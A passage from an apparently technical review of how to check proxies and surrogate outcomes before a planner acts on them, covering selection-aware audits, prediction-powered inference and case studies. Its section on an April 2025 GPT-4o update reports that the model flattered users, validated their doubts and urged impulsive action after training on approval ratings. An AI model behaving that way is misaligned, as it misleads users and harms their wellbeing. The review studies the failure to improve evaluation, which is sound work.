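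Treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, as they suggest, is risky for any single decision. The bias had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across outcomes, and if it follows a bell curve, almost 30% of estimates would be too high. If an intervention is harmful, an estimate that is too close to zero also isn't a lower bound, because it understates the harm.

The main tests did little to check comparability, because the observational sample was the control group of the same trial. Both samples therefore contained the same kind of people in the same place and years. A designer who trains the index on another population could see larger errors.

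### Bounds when surrogacy fails

Fan and colleagues' sensitivity analysis keeps the comparability assumption and calculates how far the effect could be from the surrogate index estimate if surrogacy is false. Suppose ten people have the same surrogates and five of them are treated. Under comparability, we can learn from the observational sample that their outcomes are, say, 1 to 10, but not which outcomes belong to treated people. Surrogacy implies that treated and untreated people both average 5.5. Without surrogacy, the treated people could have the values 6 to 10 and average 8 while the others average 3, or the reverse, so the effect in this group is between −5 and 5. The method calculates these bounds for every combination of surrogates and averages them.

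For yes-or-no outcomes, this gives the same range as Athey and colleagues' formula. Athey and colleagues had concluded that no effect could be ruled out when outcomes have no upper or lower limit. Fan and colleagues disagree, arguing that under comparability the distribution of outcomes at each surrogate value is known, which limits how far apart the two groups can be.

The full range is often too wide to be useful, so the method also covers intermediate cases. It measures the remaining dependence between treatment and outcome on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that surrogacy holds. In a simulated example with half of the people treated, the estimated effect under surrogacy was 1, and the true effect became negative once the dependence fell below about −0.55. An analyst may also be able to rule out dependence in one direction. For example, if smaller classes can't lower the future earnings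 of children with given test scores, the dependence can't be negative, and the surrogate index estimate is a lower bound on the true effect.

Fan and colleagues applied the method to a poverty programme in Pakistan and found that relaxing the surrogacy assumption often reversed the sign of the estimated effect. A launch decision depends mostly on that sign, so a designer should at least calculate how large a violation of the assumption would change it.

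### Launch decisions in online experiments

Large online companies run hundreds or thousands of experiments a year, so they can check a proxy against many interventions. Each experiment is one data point, made up of its effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Medical researchers do the same with collections of trials. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), on colorectal cancer, treats a strong association between the two effects as essential before anyone relies on a proxy. A single trial can't establish that association because, as *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out, a correct prediction in one experiment does not imply correct predictions in others.

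Using whole experiments as data points also requires weaker assumptions. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a preprint, regresses long-term effects on short-term effects across past experiments. The relation then has to hold only for average effects, not for the full distribution of individual outcomes. However, the analyst needs at least as many experiments as short-term measurements, and usually far more.

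*PROXIMA* (Amudala 2026, preprint) scores a proxy by how well effects on the proxy correlate with long-term effects, how often the two have the same sign, and how often the proxy gives the wrong direction within groups of users. It tests this score on experiments simulated from two public data sets. One was an advertising trial with 14 million records, split at random into 50 experiments, with website visits as the proxy and purchases or other conversions as the outcome. The other had 7,176 users of a video service and 30 experiments, with early activity as the proxy and later viewing as the outcome.

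The best proxies led to the right launch decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments, which Amudala reports as 98.4% average agreement. But launching was the right decision in exactly those 79 cases, so launching every change without looking at any data would have done equally well. The one wrong decision was to launch the only harmful change, so these experiments contain almost no evidence about whether the proxies can detect harm.

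Proxies had a better record at Netflix. According to Amudala, a 2023 study there covered 1,098 versions tested in 200 experiments, and predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the 63-day results did not support about one in five decisions to launch based on the proxy.

Amudala calls a group of users *fragile* if a change moves the proxy for that group in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users. Groups were fragile in 13% of cases in the advertising data, where they were based on anonymous features and so are hard to interpret. They were fragile in 68% of cases in the video data, where they were fifths of the users ranked by activity. The proxy rose overall in every video experiment, so large increases in a few groups probably outweighed falls in the rest. However, a group can be fragile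 even when the proxy is correct. If a change harms light users but helps users on average, the proxy should fall for light users, yet they would then count as fragile.

### What Meta learned from using proxies

In some real experiments, a rule of launching everything would make the wrong decision. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to check proxies. The package tests whether the labelled cases represent the target population, whether the proxy matches the outcome for individuals and gives the right overall estimate, and whether the relation between proxy and outcome is stable across experiments. Darmon and colleagues work at Meta and altered the reported figures slightly for confidentiality.

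One team used a model's immediate prediction as a proxy for a change's effect on revenue after unpaid bills, which takes more than 60 days to measure. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 (85%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. Predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in actual effects, with a slope close to 1. The model predicted individual customers badly and failed precision checks for them, but its errors largely averaged out. A proxy can therefore be poor for individuals and still useful for comparing interventions. The heart drugs' marker was the opposite case, informative about individuals but misleading about treatments.

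When Darmon and colleagues predicted each result from the other experiments, the average error was about twice the typical standard error. The team therefore uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive and waits for the real outcome when it needs to know how large the effect is. About 300 experiments a year now use this rule.

Another team wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue of accounts that had already been flagged. In that sample, 31.9% were scams, but importance weighting to match the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0%. The weights were very uneven, so even the weighted estimate is uncertain. The team considered three proxies, and the one that agreed most closely with the experts did well on the labelled accounts. With the weights applied, the three detected only 17%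 to 32% of scams. They worked on flagged accounts but failed on the much larger group of ordinary accounts, and the team rejected all three.

Meta rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe. In one of these, the rejection stopped the company from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. Much of the work in all six was practical. Teams often had not recorded the proxy at the time of the experiment, or kept proxy and outcome in systems that were hard to link. Some chose a slightly worse proxy because it fitted their existing decision rules. Teams also had to repeat the checks because a proxy changes with each new version, so Darmon and colleagues advise keeping the paired proxy and outcome data.

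With fewer than five past experiments, the package flags its estimate of stability as unreliable. As a rule of thumb, ten or more usually give a stable estimate of the relation between proxy and outcome, but with fewer than about 30, the intervals need a special correction. If the relation varies unpredictably between experiments, no adjustment can correct the prediction, and the designer can only report a wider range.

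### When the next action is a new kind of action

Past trials are good evidence of how well a proxy will work for a new intervention if that intervention could plausibly have come from the same process as the old ones. Meta's revenue proxy probably meets this condition, as long as the next experiment is a familiar type of product change and the team uses only the sign of the proxy's effect. Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of interventions, however many people took part in each. If a proxy had the right sign in each of 27 independent trials, its error rate on similar interventions could still be as high as 10.5% at the 95% confidence level.

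Evidence from past trials is weaker when a planner invents new kinds of action, because whether a proxy is a good surrogate for the outcome depends partly on the intervention. For example, clicks may be a good surrogate when the intervention is any informative advert but useless when it is clickbait. A new kind of action may affect the outcome through a causal path that no past action used, and neither a long record of trials nor perfect overlap in the proxy's values would reveal the problem.

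The planner's search makes it more likely to choose such actions, as with the flaw in one plan out of a thousand. Even if 1% of possible interventions had such a flaw, a record of 27 randomly chosen interventions would have a 76% chance of including none with the flaw. Past trials usually tested ideas that people thought reasonable, so these harmful interventions may be even rarer in the record than among a planner's candidates.

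Designers can measure part of this risk by sorting past interventions into classes and predicting the outcomes in each class from the others. An online shop could fit the relation between proxy and outcome on changes to prices and page layout, then test it on changes to notifications. This test is harder than leaving out one experiment at a time, because the prediction can't draw on similar experiments. In medicine, Bujkiewicz, Ciani and Heeg suggest statistical methods that share information across treatments and treatment classes when there are few trials, and this kind of test would show whether that sharing is justified. If the predictions are accurate, they support using the proxy for new actions that differ from past ones about as much as the classes differ from each other. If the planner proposes something more unusual, the designer can exclude it or try it on a small scale and measure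 the outcome.

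## New outcome labels on the plans the planner selects

A designer can avoid many of the assumptions behind methods that use surrogates, reweighting or unlabelled plans by carrying out some of the plans the planner selects and recording their outcomes. New labels are hard to obtain, so it matters which plans the designer labels.

### Auditing the picks

Ma and Zhao describe a *selection-aware audit*, which tests the proxy and the selection step together. The designer fixes the proxy, the number of candidates N and the definition of a bad pick, for example a plan whose true value is more than a set tolerance below its score. The designer then

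1. draws a fresh pool of N candidates from the source that the planner will use;
2. lets the proxy choose one;
3. obtains the true outcome of that plan only;
4. repeats this with new pools and counts the bad picks.

Suppose the planner picks each plan from 1,000 candidates, and the designer wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of its picks are bad. If more than 5% were bad, the chance of 59 good picks in a row would be below 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so 59 audited picks without a failure are enough. This number doesn't depend on how many candidates the planner chooses from. The proxy has to score 59,000 candidates, but scoring takes little compute, and only 59 plans need outcome labels.

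A random-sample audit labels candidates regardless of their scores. The planner can pick a bad candidate only if the pool contains one, so if a share p of candidates are bad, the share of bad picks from pools of 1,000 is at most 1,000p. To keep this worst case at 5%, the designer has to show that p is at most 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 labels with no bad candidates.

An audit that allows no failures will reject many good planners. If only 1% of a planner's picks are bad, a sample of 59 will include at least one bad pick 45% of the time. The designer can instead decide in advance to label 181 picks and allow up to four failures. That gives the same assurance, and the same planner passes 96% of the time.

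Random samples can also mislead in practice. Ma and Zhao trained two linear proxies on one task by the same method. The first overrated 24.7% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the second 25.2%. When each proxy chose from 1,000 candidates, the first made no bad picks and the second made only bad picks. On another task, ten linear proxies each overrated 28% to 33% of random candidates, but four of them picked badly more than 97% of the time and five less than 1% of the time. The designer therefore has to audit the exact proxy the planner will use, because results from another proxy trained the same way are weak evidence about how it will perform.

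The audit also has to copy the whole selection step. *Poolwise*, a preprint by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), studied reward models that select training data from answers to many different prompts. The study kept the highest-scoring share of the answers and measured its quality with independent ratings. In one set of experiments, the reward model that was best at ranking answers to the same prompt selected a lower-rated set than a model trained to match each prompt's average rating. A test that compared answers only within prompts would have favoured the wrong model.

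### Better plans that the proxy passed over

Labelling the selected plan shows whether its outcome is worse than its proxy score, but not whether the pool contained a better plan. If the planner always selects a plan worth 0.5 and the proxy scores it at 0.5, the proxy passes the audit even if every pool contains a plan worth 0.9.

The designer can measure regret directly by labelling every candidate. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) did this for 29 maths problems with 16 proofs each. Three experts scored all 464 proofs, so each evaluator's picks could be compared with the best proof available. Each pick requires labels for all the candidates, so this method is rarely practical with 1,000 candidates.

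Ma and Zhao propose a test with two labels per round. The designer uses the proxy to pick from N − 1 candidates, draws one more candidate at random, and labels both. The round counts as a failure if the extra candidate is better than the pick by more than ε. If this happens in a share q of rounds, regret exceeds ε in at most a share N × q of pools of size N, because any of the N candidates could be the one wrongly passed over.

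Because of the factor of N, this takes many labels. To show that regret exceeds ε in at most 5% of pools of 1,000, the designer has to show that q is at most 0.00005. That takes about 60,000 rounds without a failure, or 120,000 labels. Ma and Zhao prove that the number of labels needed for any audit with this guarantee must grow in proportion to N in the worst case, unless the audit usually rejects even a harmless proxy. This is because an excellent plan could be anywhere among the many that the proxy scores low, and only labeling can find it. For this example, however, their proof gives a minimum of only 2,250 labels, so an audit that uses far fewer than 120,000 may still be possible.

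The test is also conservative, because it counts an extra candidate that beats the pick even if the proxy would have chosen that candidate. Suppose ε is zero and a proxy scores every plan at its true value, so its regret is always zero. The extra candidate will be the best of the N in one round out of N, so q is 1/N and the bound on the failure rate is 100%. Ma and Zhao point out that the designer could count only the rounds in which the proxy scores the extra candidate below the pick. A perfect proxy would then never fail, and the change requires no more labels. Their experiments used the original count.

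A designer may only need picks that are good enough. Ma and Zhao label 120 picks and use the 12th-lowest true value as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future picks will fall below it. This guarantee holds even with a poor proxy, but the floor will be low. In 16 tests, no more than 15% of picks fell below the floor. A floor calibrated on 120 random candidates worked for other random candidates, but in the worst test 99% of the planner's picks fell below it.

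### How well the audit predicted performance

Ma and Zhao tried the two-label audit on the same 432 proxies they had used to test R². The table shows how strongly each measure rank-correlates with the regret of best-of-100 selection. Proxies with "biased" training data learned only from the worse half of the candidates.

| Task and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | Share of random pairs in the wrong order | R² |
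|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a regression model, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Tuning a regression model, biased | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tuning a classifier, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Tuning a classifier, biased | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Neural network designs, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Neural network designs, biased | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

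With 120 rounds, or 240 labels, the audit still tracked regret better than R² did in every row. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this is partly expected, because the audit repeats on a small scale the selection it is supposed to predict. Although 240 labels were enough to compare proxies in these tasks, they are far too few to certify that large regret is rare.

An audited proxy can also reduce the number of true evaluations. Finding a neural network design in the top 1% by random sampling takes 100 evaluations on average. Ma and Zhao used a proxy to pick one of 100 candidates and evaluated only that one, which was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time. This took about four evaluations per top-1% design, a 25-fold reduction. The reduction is 14-fold for a search that finds 100 such designs, and sixfold for one that finds 25, if we include the 200 evaluations used to train the proxy and the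 120 used to audit it.

Random drawing is a weak baseline, and a search that learns from its own evaluations might narrow the gap. The saving also applies only if any sufficiently good design is acceptable. A designer who has to prove which item on a fixed list is best must evaluate every item if nothing is known about how the items' values are related.

### Scores as proposals and as evidence

Under Ma and Zhao's rule, the designer can use a proxy's scores freely to propose plans and train models, but must rely on true outcomes to decide which plans to rule out, when to stop and what value to report.

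They justify the rule with a simple counterexample. Suppose plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 1, but the proxy scores A at 1 and B at 0. In each round, a system records each plan's proxy score as if it were a measured outcome. After k rounds, it gives each plan an interval of its average recorded score ± 1/√k. By the fifth round, A's interval is entirely above B's, so the system certifies A without having tried either plan. Further rounds narrow the intervals around the same wrong values.

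The same thing can happen with a learned world model, because an imagined episode is still a prediction even when it looks realistic. If a designer counts imagined episodes as trials, the system can certify the worse of two policies before running any real episodes.

When certification uses only true outcomes, a bad proxy can waste evaluations, but it can't raise the chance of a wrong certificate above the level the designer chose. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a proxy trained on biased data predicted a value of 0.43 for the candidate it selected, but the true value was 0.34. A search that evaluated its candidates did not produce such inflated values, even when the same proxy proposed the candidates.

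Full certification can require a very large number of evaluations. On a list of 1,152 model settings with noisy evaluations, certifying that a setting was close to the best took an average of 480,555 evaluations. A search that recommended a setting without a guarantee used 340.

The counterexample applies to scores that count as measurements. It doesn't rule out estimates that use scores after correcting them with true outcomes.

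### Correcting scores with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines scores for many plans with labels for a few. Suppose a planner has selected several thousand plans, and the proxy's mean score for them is 0.80. The designer chooses 100 of these plans at random and labels each success 1 and each failure 0. The proxy's scores for these 100 plans exceed the labels by 0.15 on average, so the estimated success rate of all the selected plans is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

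Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that this approach gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the scores. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the scores:

estimate = λ × (mean score of unlabelled plans) + mean of (label − λ × score) over labelled plans

The estimate equals the calculation above when λ = 1 and the average label when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a preprint, notes that the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the scores are biased. With a suitable λ, the estimate is no noisier than the average label.

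Better scores make the estimate more precise. In the example, the 100 labels alone would give a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.74. If the differences between label and score have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval shrinks to about 0.59 to 0.71. Getting the same precision without the scores would take about 250 labels.

The gain may be much smaller for the plans a planner selects, because they tend to have similar, high scores. If every selected plan has a score close to 0.80, subtracting the scores removes almost none of the variation in the labels. The method reduces the number of labels needed only if proxy scores correlate with outcomes among the selected plans.

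The 100 labelled plans must also be a random sample of the selected plans. If the designer used old labelled plans instead, and the proxy overrated those by only 0.02, the estimate would be 0.78.

Designers can calculate in advance how many labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a preprint, gives formulas and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads to samples that are too small. The standard method assumes that the unlabelled cases are real. According to *PERRY* (2025), imagined episodes need a different method because the model generates the episode as well as its outcome.

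### When a certificate lapses

A certificate from an audit applies to one trained proxy, one source of candidates and one number of candidates. It no longer applies if the designer retrains the proxy, even on the audit's own labels. The new proxy's scores can't renew the certificate, for the same reason that proxy scores couldn't certify plan A.

A change in the source of candidates can also invalidate the certificate. If the distribution of candidates shifts by a total variation distance of β, the share of bad picks can rise by up to N × β, where N is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, a shift of 0.0001 could add 10 percentage points, and a designer is unlikely to detect a change that small.

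The damage may be much smaller in practice. Ma and Zhao audited proxies that chose from 100 neural network designs, then added weak designs to the source. The share of picks below the certified floor stayed within the permitted 20% for every proxy until β reached about 0.2, and the highest share at β = 0.39 was 27%. A new audit with 120 labels restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

Ma and Zhao also changed the outcome from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on two other sets, and new audits gave valid floors in all 24 cases. This was a mild change, because designs that did well on one set usually did well on the others. Designers usually can't measure β, so Ma and Zhao recommend a new audit after any change.

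If a proxy fails, it helps to correct its highest scores first. In simulated design tasks, Ma and Zhao replaced scores with true values, in batches of increasing size, until the proxy passed again. Starting with the highest scores took between 50 and 530 corrections, while 6,400 corrections in random order were never enough. However, labelling only top-scoring plans was a poor way to train a proxy initially. On one difficult task, it took 1,800 training labels to produce a proxy that could pass, compared with 600 for random labelling, because the proxy learned too little about other regions that it had wrongly scored high or low.

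### Keeping the audit data sealed

If a designer audits several proxies and deploys the one with the best result, that result is partly luck, like the score of the top-scoring plan in a search. The preprint *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) studies this problem in a different setting, where "proxy" means a substitute data set, such as synthetic records that researchers release because they can't share the originals.

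Their procedure requires researchers to finish all development and write down the losses that matter and their acceptable limits before opening a sealed set of target data. In 5,000 simulated trials with 20 candidate data sets, choosing the candidate that looked best on the target data and validating it on the same data approved an invalid candidate 43.46% of the time. Validating the chosen candidate on a sealed set reduced this to 3.08%.

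Mahato and Dhungana also ask whether the process that generates the data sets is reliable. A designer who regularly retrains a proxy has a similar question about the training recipe, since one good proxy may have been luck. Their direct method tests many independently generated data sets on the same sealed data, calculates a lower confidence limit on the share that pass, and subtracts an allowance for invalid data sets that pass by chance. For example, if 950 of 1,000 pass, the lower limit is about 93.5%. Subtracting an allowance of 4 percentage points gives a lower limit of about 89.5% on the share of data sets that are valid.

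In simulations where the process was 95% reliable and the evidence about each data set was moderate, the direct method confirmed a reliability above 80% in 64.2% of trials, compared with 5.6% for certifying the data sets individually. Individual certification was better when the evidence was strong. In the audits of real data, the direct method was never the only method to reach a decision.

*ProxyGuard* keeps a search over candidates from contaminating the evidence, but it doesn't run a planner. Its sealed data would reveal errors caused by the planner's search only if the data consisted of plans the planner selected. A selection-aware audit includes that search, but a designer who uses the audit to choose between proxies needs a new set of selected plans to certify the chosen proxy.

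### Trials that fill gaps in a log

If a log already covers much of what a new policy does, a designer can concentrate new trials on the rest. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, a preprint, call these trials *probes*. They combine the log and the probes, and weight each record by how often the new policy would be in that situation and take that action. They choose the probes to minimise

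Ψ = Σ d² ÷ q

where d is the share of the new policy's time spent on each combination of situation and action, and q is the share of the combined data on that combination. Ψ is the average squared weight, so the effective sample size is the number of records divided by Ψ.

Suppose the new policy spends half its time in each half of a workspace, but 90 of 100 logged records come from the left half. The effective sample size is 36. Adding 20 records from the new policy raises it to 67, while adding 20 from the right half instead raises it to 90.

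Real probes can't start anywhere the designer likes, because they have to reach the right half by ordinary actions. The designer also doesn't know exactly where the new policy will go. Li and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They use the data so far to estimate how actions change the situation, predict where the new policy would go, design probes that can reach the gaps, run them and update the estimates. These are typical errors (root mean squared) in three of their tests:

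| Task | Logged episodes | New trials | Log only | Log and new policy's own runs | Log and designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (true value 3.0) | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Lunar lander (true value about 14) | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

With 200 new trials in the grid world, the new policy's own runs were about as good as designed probes, and they were better in one of seven driving settings. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, running the new policy and taking an unweighted average of the outcomes.

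This method estimates average value, and Li and colleagues leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work. Designed probes are not necessarily safer than the new policy's own runs, because they target situations that the new policy would reach and the old one mostly avoided.

### Slow, dangerous and undefined outcomes

A designer can carry out 59 picks in parallel, but if the outcome is five-year survival, the results still take five years. The certificate will be useful only if the designer keeps the same proxy and source of candidates until then. In the meantime, a surrogate endpoint can provide only a provisional answer.

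To show with 95% confidence that the rate of a dangerous failure is below ρ, a designer needs about 3/ρ trials without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000 plans, that is about 30,000 trials. If the true rate is ρ, 3/ρ trials will cause three failures on average, so direct audits are suitable only for failures that the designer can tolerate a few times.

Running those 30,000 trials in a simulator hurts nobody, but simulated outcomes are predictions, not measurements of the real outcome. They are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, since a bad simulated outcome gives the designer a specific plan to investigate. If the planner searched in the same simulator, the plans it selected may also look good because of the simulator's errors, so the audit needs a different simulator or real trials.

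Some evidence suggests that failures found in simulation also occur outside it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, wrong-drawer failures rose both in simulation and on the physical robot, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The driving study by Li and colleagues used logs of real traffic, but all its probes ran in a simulator, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be on a road.

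A few real trials can correct a simulator the same way they correct a proxy. Suppose 97% of several thousand picks succeed in simulation, and 100 of those picks, chosen at random, succeed 4 percentage points less often in reality than in simulation. The estimated real success rate is then 93%. But if 1% of picks have a dangerous flaw that the simulator doesn't reproduce, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 picks has it.

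Small staged trials can limit the risk by starting with little optimisation pressure. If at most 5% of picks from 100 candidates are bad, at most 50% of picks from 1,000 can be bad, because the winner among 1,000 is also the winner of one of ten batches of 100. Similarly, doubling the number of candidates can at most double the share of bad picks.

A designer can therefore start with a small N and double it after each successful audit, with a known limit on how much worse each step can be. After about 600 good picks in a row from pools of 100, the designer could certify the 5% standard for pools of 1,000 without running the larger search. This reasoning requires independently drawn candidates, so it fails for methods such as CEM, where a longer search can produce candidates that a shorter one would almost never reach.

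If nobody can judge some of the outcomes, the designer can at least report how much the result depends on them. Suppose judges approve 49 of 59 selected plans and can't decide about the other 10. The 95% upper limit on the share of bad plans is about 6% if the designer leaves out the undecided plans and about 27% if the designer counts them as failures. Neither limit accounts for bad plans that the judges approved.

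## Deployed systems whose proxies had passed earlier tests

Even an audit of a planner's own picks can miss a failure if it records the wrong outcome. This probably happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone. Within days OpenAI withdrew it because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong.

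### A chatbot update that users liked in testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weighted combination of these signals is the proxy. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

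OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

- Offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations focused mostly on users who want to cause harm.
- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off.

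None of the evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions, and launched the update because of the users' response.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

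*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, later revised parts of this account. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem, and the article places the channel's creation before the launch decision. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that more than one recent update had this fault, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

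The article also describes a second round of optimisation, in which OpenAI made many candidate versions, kept the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and compared these in A/B tests. It chose the version whose answers users preferred and that brought more of them back each day. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the choice of version, much like best-of-N applied to a policy already trained on a similar signal.

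A wrong measure explains this failure better than a distribution gap. The A/B test was a small trial of the selected model with real users, so it collected new labels from the right distribution. But those labels were thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which record whether people like an answer, not whether it is good for them. The update had also been trained on thumbs ratings, so those in the test were a poor independent check. A distribution gap may have contributed, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

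*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) supports this reading with a theoretical analysis of prompts in which the user holds a false belief. As with Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer failures, light optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing with the user gets a higher average reward than correcting them. The size of the increase depends on how often the model already agrees. If the reward doubles the odds of agreement, a model that agrees 20% of the time will rise to 33%, while one that agrees 1% of the time will rise only to 2%.

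In this analysis, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, which comes from people who prefer agreeable answers. A designer could therefore look for the bias in ordinary answers before optimisation. But Shapira and colleagues also show that a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can cause sycophancy under strong optimisation, even if corrections score higher on average, and a test on ordinary answers could miss those few. Their experiments used other models, so the results support a mechanism for GPT-4o's behaviour but don't prove that it was the cause.

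In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In its second, it committed to adding sycophancy tests and an optional early testing phase to the launch process, and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The final commitment is the most relevant here because it lets OpenAI overrule the proxy based on other evidence.

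### Compounds that an automated laboratory reported as new

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, uses robots that mix and heat powders to make inorganic compounds previously known only from computer predictions. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

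The laboratory relied on two proxies. The first was a calculated energy, which predicts whether a compound is stable or will tend to break down into others. The second was an automated reading of X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a powder are arranged. A neural network identified the compounds in each sample, and another program checked the result by fitting a model of their crystal structures to the pattern. If the target compound made up half of the sample or less, the laboratory tried other recipes until one succeeded or none were left.

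This search put some optimisation pressure on the X-ray reading because the laboratory tried 353 recipes, about six per target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed recipes, and its errors were independent, a target that never formed would have a 26% chance of counting as a success after six attempts. Errors on the same target are probably correlated, so the true effect may be smaller.

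The team had also tried to exclude known compounds. It used only targets labelled "theoretical" in the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials. It then removed any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data for 43 products, including two made with human help, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, and concluded that none were new. Their main objection was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements can share positions at random (*disorder*). About two thirds of the products were probably known compounds that were disordered versions of the predicted ones.

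The laboratory's team replied with a formal correction in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand, in an analysis that reviewers assessed, and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

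| Account | Count | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 41 of 58 | The target formed and was described as new |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 0 of 43 | The product is new to science |
| Correction, 2026 | 36 of 57 | The target formed, even if partly disordered |

Much of the difference between 0 and 36 comes from these definitions, because only one side counts a known, disordered version of a target as a success. The two sides also disagree about the evidence. Leeman and colleagues argue that known compounds, or mixtures of them, often fit the patterns better than the targets do. Szymanski and colleagues say in the amended paper that, for each of the 36, no fit was satisfactory without the target. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, concludes that the record supports the laboratory's automated operation, but that claims about which compounds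 it made, and whether they were new, should follow the correction.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), an outside group, tested similar predictions by hand in the preprint *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Six formed a predicted stable structure, and three of these were clearly new compounds. Another ten formed disordered versions. The success rate is 9% counting only new compounds that were ordered as predicted, but could be as high as 47% if known compounds and disordered versions are included. Neither figure estimates the A-Lab's success rate, because the 34 compounds were mostly metallic, whereas the A-Lab's targets were mainly oxides and phosphates.

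Results also vary widely between families of compounds. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, researchers in one earlier study made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family in the expected structure, while researchers studying sulfides and selenides made none of 15. Success with calculated stability in one family is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

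A distribution gap is a good explanation for the problems in identifying the compounds. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its neural network learned to recognise them from patterns simulated from calculated, ordered structures. Many of the real products seem to have been disordered. The measure of novelty was itself wrong, because a compound can be missing from a database and still be known to chemists.

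Selection makes the novelty error more common, because a search for stable compounds that the records don't contain will find both undiscovered compounds and known ones that the records omit or mislabel. After screening out known compounds, Di Gianluca and colleagues made three that a more thorough literature search showed were already known. One was in the main database of experimental crystal structures, but the Materials Project had still labelled it theoretical.

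Experts exposed the problem by re-examining the products, and Ma and Zhao cite the case to support auditing a system's actual picks. When success is defined as "new to science", a literature search for each product could have found many of the known compounds before publication.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The GPT-4o update and the A-Lab both involved a search that could amplify a proxy's errors. In the US health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, the label was wrong before any search began. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost as a proxy for medical need. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) summarises the finding that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

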